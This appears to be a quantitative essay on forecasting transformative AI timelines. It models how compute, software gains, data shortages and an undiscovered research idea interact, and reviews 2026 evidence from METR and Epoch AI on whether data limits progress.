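Karpathy's account of his career suggests that some advances in AI depend on earlier ones. At OpenAI he worked on Universe, a project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because agents that began by pressing keys at random received rewards too rarely to learn. Today's computer-using agents work better because developers build them on language models, which did not exist in a useful form at the time. He thinks the field has tried several times to build complete agents too early.

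The gamma distribution also fits the way experts talk about dates. An exponential distribution makes discovery more likely next year than in any later year, and few people who say "about a decade" mean that. If the ends of Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years are the 10th and 90th percentiles, which he did not say, a gamma distribution with four steps at λ = 0.34 fits it closely. A research programme could plausibly consist of four steps averaging about three years each, but many other distributions would also fit those two numbers.

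When the number of missing ideas is uncertain, a forecaster can give each possible number a weight and average the results. Kannegieter's "breakthrough or two" might be represented by equal weights on k = 1 and k = 2, which gives a 73% chance of finding the missing ideas within ten years at λ = 0.2.

### Choosing the rate

Past breakthroughs are the most direct guide to λ. Karpathy recalls two or three "seismic shifts" in about 15 years, and says they come with almost surprising regularity. That implies a λ of 0.13 to 0.2, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 could easily have produced three shifts in that time. The total depends on who is counting, since Karpathy includes the turn to training agents on Atari and other games, which he calls a misstep. It also covers every major change of direction, while the forecaster needs the rate at which the field finds the particular idea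 that is missing. If one shift in three supplied that idea, λ would fall to between 0.04 and 0.07.

A forecaster can also ask how long the problem has been open. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the life of a problem, and the problem has been open for T years, the chance that someone solves it in the next t years is

t ÷ (T + t)

For catastrophic forgetting, with T = 35, this gives a 12.5% chance within five years and 22% within ten. The start date is debatable, though, because forgetting in toy networks is an old problem, while work on language models that can learn a job has attracted serious money for only a few years. With T = 5, the chance within ten years is 67%.

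The field's growth explains part of that difference, because a year of research in 1990 involved far fewer people than a year now. If effort on the problem has grown 20% a year and continues to, all past work amounts to about 5.5 years at today's rate, and the next ten years will add another 28.5. Applying the same rule to effort instead of time gives 28.5 ÷ (5.5 + 28.5), or 84%. For any steady growth, this calculation matches the exponential model, with λ equal to the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. λ is 0.18 at 20% growth and about 0.1 at 10%.

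The method breaks down when growth is very fast. Frontier research labour grew an estimated 1,000 to 10,000-fold over 13 years, which would put λ between 0.53 and 0.71, so someone should find the idea in about a year. But most of that labour went into scaling and products. Sutskever complains that scaling led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. The relevant figure is how fast the number of people working on the missing idea is growing, which nobody has measured.

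Automation of research could raise λ by far more than hiring could. If automated researchers arrive after τ years and multiply the rate by s, the chance that the idea is still missing at a later time t is

e^(−λτ − sλ(t − τ))

With λ = 0.1, τ = 3 and a speed-up of s = 3.2, which follows from Forethought's assumptions about AI labour, the median wait falls from 6.9 years to 4.2. With a tenfold speed-up, it is 3.4 years, or about five months after the automated researchers arrive. If Reed is right that automated researchers are poor at new paradigms, s is close to 1 and the median wait stays near 6.9 years.

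Evidence on s is thin. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 455* that, if scaling trends continue, we should prepare for models creative enough to replace human researchers in proposing new research paths. Sutskever expects diminishing returns from many copies of one researcher, because a field needs people who think differently. Language models from different companies are also very similar, which he attributes to training on the same text. A million automated researchers may therefore have fewer distinct ideas than a million human researchers would.

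Ege Erdil, who helped to re-fit the Chinchilla scaling law, thinks compute and data would hold automated researchers back as well. He believes most important innovations take a lot of compute to discover and work only at large scale. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in compute. Sutskever disagrees that discovery takes so much compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom, was trained on two graphics processors. The Transformer's inventors used no more than 64 for any experiment, equivalent to about two of today's. These examples show that researchers can find a great idea with little compute. Picking it out from its rivals takes more, and the examples don't show that anyone could have done that at the same scale.

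| Guide | Chance of the idea within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three shifts in 15 years | 49–63% | 74–86% |
| Problem open for 35 years | 12.5% | 22% |
| Research effort growing 10–20% a year | 38–60% | 61–84% |
| Karpathy's decade, as an average wait | 39% | 63% |
| Sutskever's 5 to 20 years, with four steps | 9% | 44% |
| λ = 0.1, then a 3.2-fold speed-up after three years | 61% | 92% |

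The ten-year estimates run from 22% to 92%, so a central λ of about 0.1 with a range from 0.03 to 0.3 is as precise as the evidence allows. The forecaster should draw λ at random from that range rather than use its average. If λ is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.3, there is a 28% chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years. At the average rate of 0.165, the chance would be 4%.

### How ideas and data shortages interact

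A data shortage can end because developers collect enough data or because someone finds a method that needs less:

length of the shortage = the smaller of G and T_idea

G is again the collection time, and T_idea is the time until the discovery. If λ is constant, the average length is (1 − e^(−λG)) ÷ λ.

Suppose developers have 5% of the expert data they need, the upper end of Mercor's estimate, and their stock doubles every year. Collecting the rest takes 4.3 years. With λ = 0.1, the idea has a 35% chance of arriving first, and the shortage lasts 3.5 years on average. A forecaster who added the two delays, 4.3 years for data and an average of 10 years for the idea, would get 14.3 years, about four times too long.

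An idea that improves sample efficiency can shorten the data shortage even if it doesn't end it outright. If the stock of data doubles every year, cutting the amount needed k-fold ends the shortage log₂(k) years sooner. Halving the need saves one year, and a tenfold cut saves 3.3 years.

Data collection also limits how late the forecast can run. In the example with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, suppose eight years of gathering data would let developers do without the idea. The median stays at 6.7 years, but the 90th percentile falls from 16.1 years back to 9.0, because developers no longer need the idea after eight years. Kokotajlo's suggestion that learning from a whole fleet of agents could compensate for poor data efficiency is an example of data replacing a missing idea.

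The calculation fails where data and ideas can't replace each other. On LeCun's view, no amount of text would be enough, and the new systems would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific measurements. Developers can't be sure what to collect until the new method exists, so at least some of the collection would have to come after the discovery, adding to the total time. That delay might be short because video is abundant. Reed's argument leads to a different exception, where no relevant data exists at all. Even a method that needs a thousand times less data would then have nothing to learn from, so the date would depend only on G.

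Continual learning could provide a new source of data instead of reducing the need for it. AI companies currently discard most of what their models could learn on the job, which Patel calls the most valuable data they have. Sutskever imagines releasing a system like a very able 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, that learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one. Researchers would first have to discover how to make this kind of learning work, and the system would then gather data only as fast as it did the job, though many copies could work at once.

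Data can also affect the rate of discovery. If researchers need real problems to judge learning algorithms, as Reed argues, λ should start low and rise as AI companies gain access to real work. If λ is 0.05 for three years and 0.15 afterwards, the chance of finding the idea within ten years is 70%, compared with 78% if λ is 0.15 from the start.

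## A worked forecast and how to check it against events

This example shows how compute, software, data and a missing idea combine in a forecast. Every input is illustrative. Most are round numbers in or near the range that existing estimates support, but the weights on the three data cases are guesses because nobody has estimated them.

| Input | Illustrative value | What estimates suggest |
|---|---|---|
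| Growth in effective compute still needed | 10,000-fold | About 10,000-fold between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, according to Davidson |
| Growth of training compute | 4-fold a year | 2.6- to 5-fold |
| Growth of software efficiency | 3-fold a year | 5- to 10-fold, with wide uncertainty |
| Data's share of software gains | One-half | One-half to two-thirds |
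| Extra data needed in a key domain | 100-fold | 20- to 50-fold, from Mercor's figure for the shortfall |
| Growth of that data | 2-fold a year | 1.1- to 2.8-fold for expert demonstrations |
| Weights on the three data cases | 40%, 40% and 20% | No estimate exists |
| Chance that a fundamental idea is missing | 50% | 10% to 80%, depending on the milestone |
| Rate of discovery | 0.1 a year | 0.03 to 0.3 |

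### Three data cases

Training compute and software efficiency together make effective compute grow 12-fold a year. If data keeps pace with algorithms, the wait is

log(10,000) ÷ log(4 × 3) ≈ 3.7 years

This case gets 40% of the weight.

Another 40% goes to a case in which data stops improving today. Better data supplied half of past software progress, measured in logarithms, so software efficiency now grows only √3 ≈ 1.7-fold a year. The wait becomes

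log(10,000) ÷ log(4 × √3) ≈ 4.8 years

Losing half of software progress costs only 1.1 years because compute keeps growing.

The remaining 20% goes to a shortage in one domain that the milestone can't do without, such as records of long research projects. Developers need 100 times as much of this data as they have, and their stock doubles every year:

log(100) ÷ log(2) ≈ 6.6 years

In this case, the compute is ready after 3.7 years and sits waiting for data for another 2.9.

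F(t), the probability that compute and data are both sufficient by year t, therefore rises in steps. It is 0% until year 3.7, then 40% until 4.8, 80% until 6.6, and 100% from then on.

### The missing idea

The forecast also includes a 50% chance that a fundamental idea is missing, independent of the data cases. The discovery-rate formula multiplies F(t) by 1 − 0.5 × e^(−0.1t), the chance that no missing idea is blocking progress. After five years that chance is 70%, so the forecast is

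0.8 × 0.70 ≈ 0.56

| Years from now | Compute and data sufficient | No missing idea in the way | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| 4.8 | 80% | 69% | 55% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| 10 | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| 16 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The forecast's median is 4.8 years and its 90th percentile is about 16 years. Adding its components one at a time shows how each affects these figures.

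| What the forecast includes | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and software only | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| The three data cases as well | 4.8 years | 6.6 years |
| The missing idea as well | 4.8 years | 16 years |

The median stays the same when we allow for a missing idea, partly because the example has only three possible dates. If each date could instead fall anywhere within a year either side of its value, with equal probability, allowing for the missing idea would raise the median from 4.5 years to 5.3, while the 90th percentile would still rise from 6.6 to 16. There is a 50% chance that researchers need the idea and, if they do, a 20% chance that they haven't found it after 16 years, which leaves 10% of the total probability beyond that date.

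A forecaster who publishes only a median would therefore hide most of what the missing idea does to the forecast.

### Varying the inputs

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | By year 5 | By year 10 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 82% | 4.8 years | 16 years |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 28% | 82% | 6.3 years | 16 years |
| Data keeps pace in every case | 70% | 82% | 3.7 years | 16 years |
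| Key-domain shortage gets 40%, other cases 30% each | 42% | 82% | 6.6 years | 16 years |
| Collection in the key domain starts only when the compute is ready | 56% | 65% | 4.8 years | 16 years |
| 20% chance that an idea is missing | 70% | 93% | 4.8 years | 6.9 years |
| Discovery rate of 0.03 | 46% | 63% | 6.6 years | 54 years |
| Discovery rate of 0.3 | 71% | 98% | 4.8 years | 6.6 years |

Assumptions about compute and data mostly affect the forecast for the next five to seven years. Assumptions about the idea determine how long the forecast's tail is, and forecasters know less about the discovery rate than about any other input. If that rate is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.3, the 90th percentile is about 30 years, almost twice what the central rate gives.

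Slower compute growth deserves attention because chip supply limits how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One developer's compute can grow faster than that only if it takes a larger share of the chips. Anthropic has done this, increasing its spending on compute and infrastructure from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but its share can't rise indefinitely.

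The example also leaves out the chance that the idea ends the data shortage early. If the idea is a much more sample-efficient way of learning, and researchers are looking for it whether or not transformative AI requires it, the average date in the key-domain case moves from year 6.6 to year 5.5. The chance of transformative AI by year 5 rises from 56% to 64%. The median and the 90th percentile don't change, because the shortage would have ended long before year 16 anyway.

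The forecast also assumes that the chance of a missing idea is the same in every case, but present methods may be more likely to fail in a domain with very little data. If the idea is always missing in the key-domain case and missing 37.5% of the time in the others, the overall chance that it is missing is still 50%. But the chance of transformative AI by year 5 rises to 62%, because the idea is now missing more often in cases that were already late.

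### Common errors

A forecast can count data twice if someone adjusts it for data by judgement when the model already has a data term or, less obviously, if they add up delays from different shortages. The data cases above add 1.1 and 2.9 years, and adding both to the original 3.7 gives 7.7 years. But the two shortages run at the same time, so if both occurred the forecast would be 6.6 years. Rerunning the forecast with every data assumption set to "plentiful" can reveal double counting. If the result isn't 3.7 years, the forecast contains another data penalty.

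A forecast mistakes the end of public text for the end of progress if its probability curve goes flat in the year the text runs out. Suppose the text runs out in two years and data then stops improving altogether. Effective compute has grown 144-fold by that point and needs to grow another 69-fold. At the slower rate of 6.9-fold a year, this takes 2.2 years, so the milestone arrives after 4.2 years instead of 3.7.

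A forecast can go wrong by extrapolating a trend that already includes rising data spending. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. A projection has this problem if one item outgrows the whole budget. For example, if reinforcement learning uses 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it would exceed the total after 3.3 years. From then on it can grow only as fast as the total, so a forecaster has to separate the part of the old trend that can continue from the part that can't.

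It is an error to mix milestones when comparing forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi remarks of the timelines debate that "different people are talking about different things". In the example, a 15% chance that an idea is missing, which might suit the automated coder, gives a 73% chance of arrival by year 5 and a 90th percentile of 6.6 years. A 65% chance, which might suit an AI that can do the majority of jobs, gives 48% by year 5 and a 90th percentile of 19 years. Two forecasters who agree about compute, software and data could therefore publish very different dates. The error also occurs within a single forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

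Comparing forecasts from different months carries the same risk. In April 2026, Kokotajlo put the automated coder in mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That is a harder milestone, because such a system could replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers. Someone who treated both dates as forecasts of the same milestone would see a shift of about a year and underestimate the change.

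### How the data-wall warnings have fared

Sutskever spoke of "peak data" in late 2024, and Musk made a similar claim soon afterwards. If this meant that progress would stall, the stall should appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

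Progress sped up instead. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024 and connects it with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. The best score reached 174 in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5's score about 15 months earlier. That is about 19 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch AI had measured for the trend since September 2024. A single strong release explains some of the difference, and Globaia asks whether the November jump was a one-off.

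The warnings were more accurate about pre-training. While the best models gained 14 points a year, models without reasoning gained only 6. Before the acceleration, the frontier was gaining roughly 7, if the 90% figure applies to the same trend. So models that relied mainly on text improved a little more slowly than before, and reinforcement learning supplied the rest of the frontier's gain. This isn't clean evidence of a text shortage, because developers were also putting less money and effort into models without reasoning.

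Some critics of AI 2027 predicted that the shortage of long-project records could delay an automated coder by years or decades. METR's time horizons are the natural test of this prediction. According to Globaia, the horizon at a 50% success rate had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026 and has doubled every 129 days since 2023.

Those figures are evidence against any version of the argument that predicted trouble on tasks that take a working day or two. But the critics had in mind tasks that take six months, or about 1,000 hours of work. Reaching that length would take nearly six more doublings, or a little over two years at the same rate, so we can't test their claim against the trend until about the middle of 2028.

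METR's series may not last that long in its present form. When METR (2026) moved to its current task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to skip releases. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found in October 2026 that the last logged update was from 8 May, so the series has no time-horizon estimate for late 2026.

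The choice of success rate also matters. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, with one of 12 hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. The estimates are very uncertain (the interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 61 hours), but one would expect this pattern if models had learned to finish some long tasks and still lacked reliable practice at them.

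### Evidence from inside one company

The most recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing data, and interviews with about 15 employees. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the new pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

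METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up, and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI helping with the research. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months.

That is the most direct statement anyone has made about whether data is limiting a leading developer, but it deserves less weight than it seems to. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and METR said it might be missing some. Readers also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

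The estimate of the pace is fragile too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Globaia adds the objection that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a self-reinforcing process does. *METR Time Horizons* would predict such a jump if a burst of spending on reinforcement learning had caused it, but the slowdown it forecasts has not happened at Anthropic so far.

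One of METR's numbers looks at first like evidence of a bottleneck. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress had only doubled. No data shortage is needed to explain this. If labour accounts for half of software progress, as Forethought supposes, 12 times the labour speeds up software progress by √12 ≈ 3.5. With the growth rates in the worked forecast, the pace of effective compute would then rise by a factor of

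(log 4 + 3.5 × log 3) ÷ log 12 ≈ 2.1

This is close to what METR measured, though the match may be a coincidence because polls of this sort are poor evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 is not by itself evidence about data.

Forecasters reacted strongly. In April the AI Futures Project had judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, the AI-driven speed-up was 1.7 times (2^0.8 is about 1.7), which put events five months ahead of the scenario. Their new dates rest on the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm that data is plentiful.

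### What the trends cannot show

A rising trend does not rule out a data shortage, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without one. In the scenario where data stops improving, effective compute grows 6.9-fold a year instead of 12-fold, which slows progress by 22%. If Anthropic had faced that slowdown while AI assistance sped up its research, the measured 1.9 would be an acceleration of about 2.4 reduced by 22%.

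A shortage of this size would also be slow to show up in the ECI. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a 22% drag lowers growth from 14 points a year to about 11. The 90% interval for a single model's score is often 5 to 7 points wide, so the gap would take about two years to stand out.

The larger problem is which skills the trends cover. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators have had to rely on tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, which favours tidy work over messy work. Using data that OpenAI published about its own staff's work, he finds that the length of real research tasks its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam is a sceptic, his data cover only a few months, and he had no similarly detailed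 data from Anthropic. Still, if AI's performance on real work lags behind its benchmark results at a company that has all its own records, the gap is probably wider in occupations that have hardly any records.

METR's *Featured Research* summarises a study of nine benchmarks in scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Time horizons improved at broadly the same rate in these areas as in METR's original measurements, when they doubled every seven months. Robotics is short of data, so this is some evidence against the idea that progress depends closely on how much data a field has. But a field can improve as fast as coding and still be years behind it. Such a study also covers only fields that have benchmarks, so it would leave out work such as running a restaurant or negotiating a merger.

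In *AI #196* (November 2026), thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same issue describes AI as remarkably bad at writing. Developers have always had plenty of text, so if that judgement is right, writing lacks a reliable grader, and a forecast based on token counts would wrongly rank AI's writing above its mathematics.

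AI research shows a similar division. Globaia describes an Epoch AI exercise that split the work of AI researchers into 62 tasks and rated how much of each task AI handles. AI already leads in writing code, launching training runs and generating training data, while people still choose what to work on and how to divide the compute. Little data exists for these decisions. Companies may also prefer that people make them, so the ratings can't show whether AI is unable to make them or isn't allowed to.

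### Measurements that would reveal a binding shortage

A data shortage is the bottleneck when more data would bring the milestone closer and more compute would not. In the key-domain case, doubling the stock of data today brings the milestone a year closer, while doubling compute has no effect. In the case where data keeps pace, doubling effective compute saves about three months. The best test would therefore be for a developer to train in one domain on twice the data with the same compute, and then on the original data with twice the compute. Developers already test purchased datasets in a similar way, but none has published this comparison.

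Outsiders have to rely on less direct measures, such as whether models learn from practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves at a hard task with repeated attempts, and found that AI struggles to do so. A shortage of recorded examples matters most when a model can't make up for it with experience, so a sharp improvement on this benchmark would be good reason to lower the weight on the key-domain case.

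Perplexity measures progress in pre-training. It equals e^L, where L is the loss, so a model with a loss of 1.9 has a perplexity of about 6.7. According to thezvi, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-training improved over time and has called on other developers to do the same. Under the re-fitted scaling law, using the rest of the public text would lower perplexity by only about 2%, so larger gains must come from bigger models, better data or better methods. A company's perplexity figures are comparable only if it keeps testing on the same text.

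Contests with fixed data can help separate the effects of better methods from those of better data. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, doesn't let them change the training text. METR's *Notes* include an analysis of how much people and AI agents have each contributed to it. If records in such contests kept falling while progress in leading models slowed, worse data would be a more likely explanation than a lack of new methods, though the speedrun is far too small to settle the matter.

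| Measurement | What would suggest a binding shortage | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from doubling data against gain from doubling compute | Data helps and compute barely does | No published test |
| Time horizons in different fields | Coding keeps improving while fields with little data fall behind | Similar rates across nine benchmarks, at the older seven-month pace |
| Horizons on real work against benchmarks | A widening gap | Widening at OpenAI, according to Naam |
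| Learning from repeated attempts | Little improvement with practice | AI struggles on EBR-bench |
| Pre-training perplexity | Gains shrink although compute keeps growing | OpenAI has published its own series |
| Usable examples per dollar | Spending rises and output does not | No public count |

A slowdown in the ECI would not be enough to identify data as the cause, because a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could also produce one. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported, according to the Indian Express. A data shortage should slow progress less evenly than either of the other causes. Fields with reliable graders and plenty of practice material would keep improving at close to their old rate while the others fell behind, whereas a chip shortage or a pause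 in training would slow all fields.
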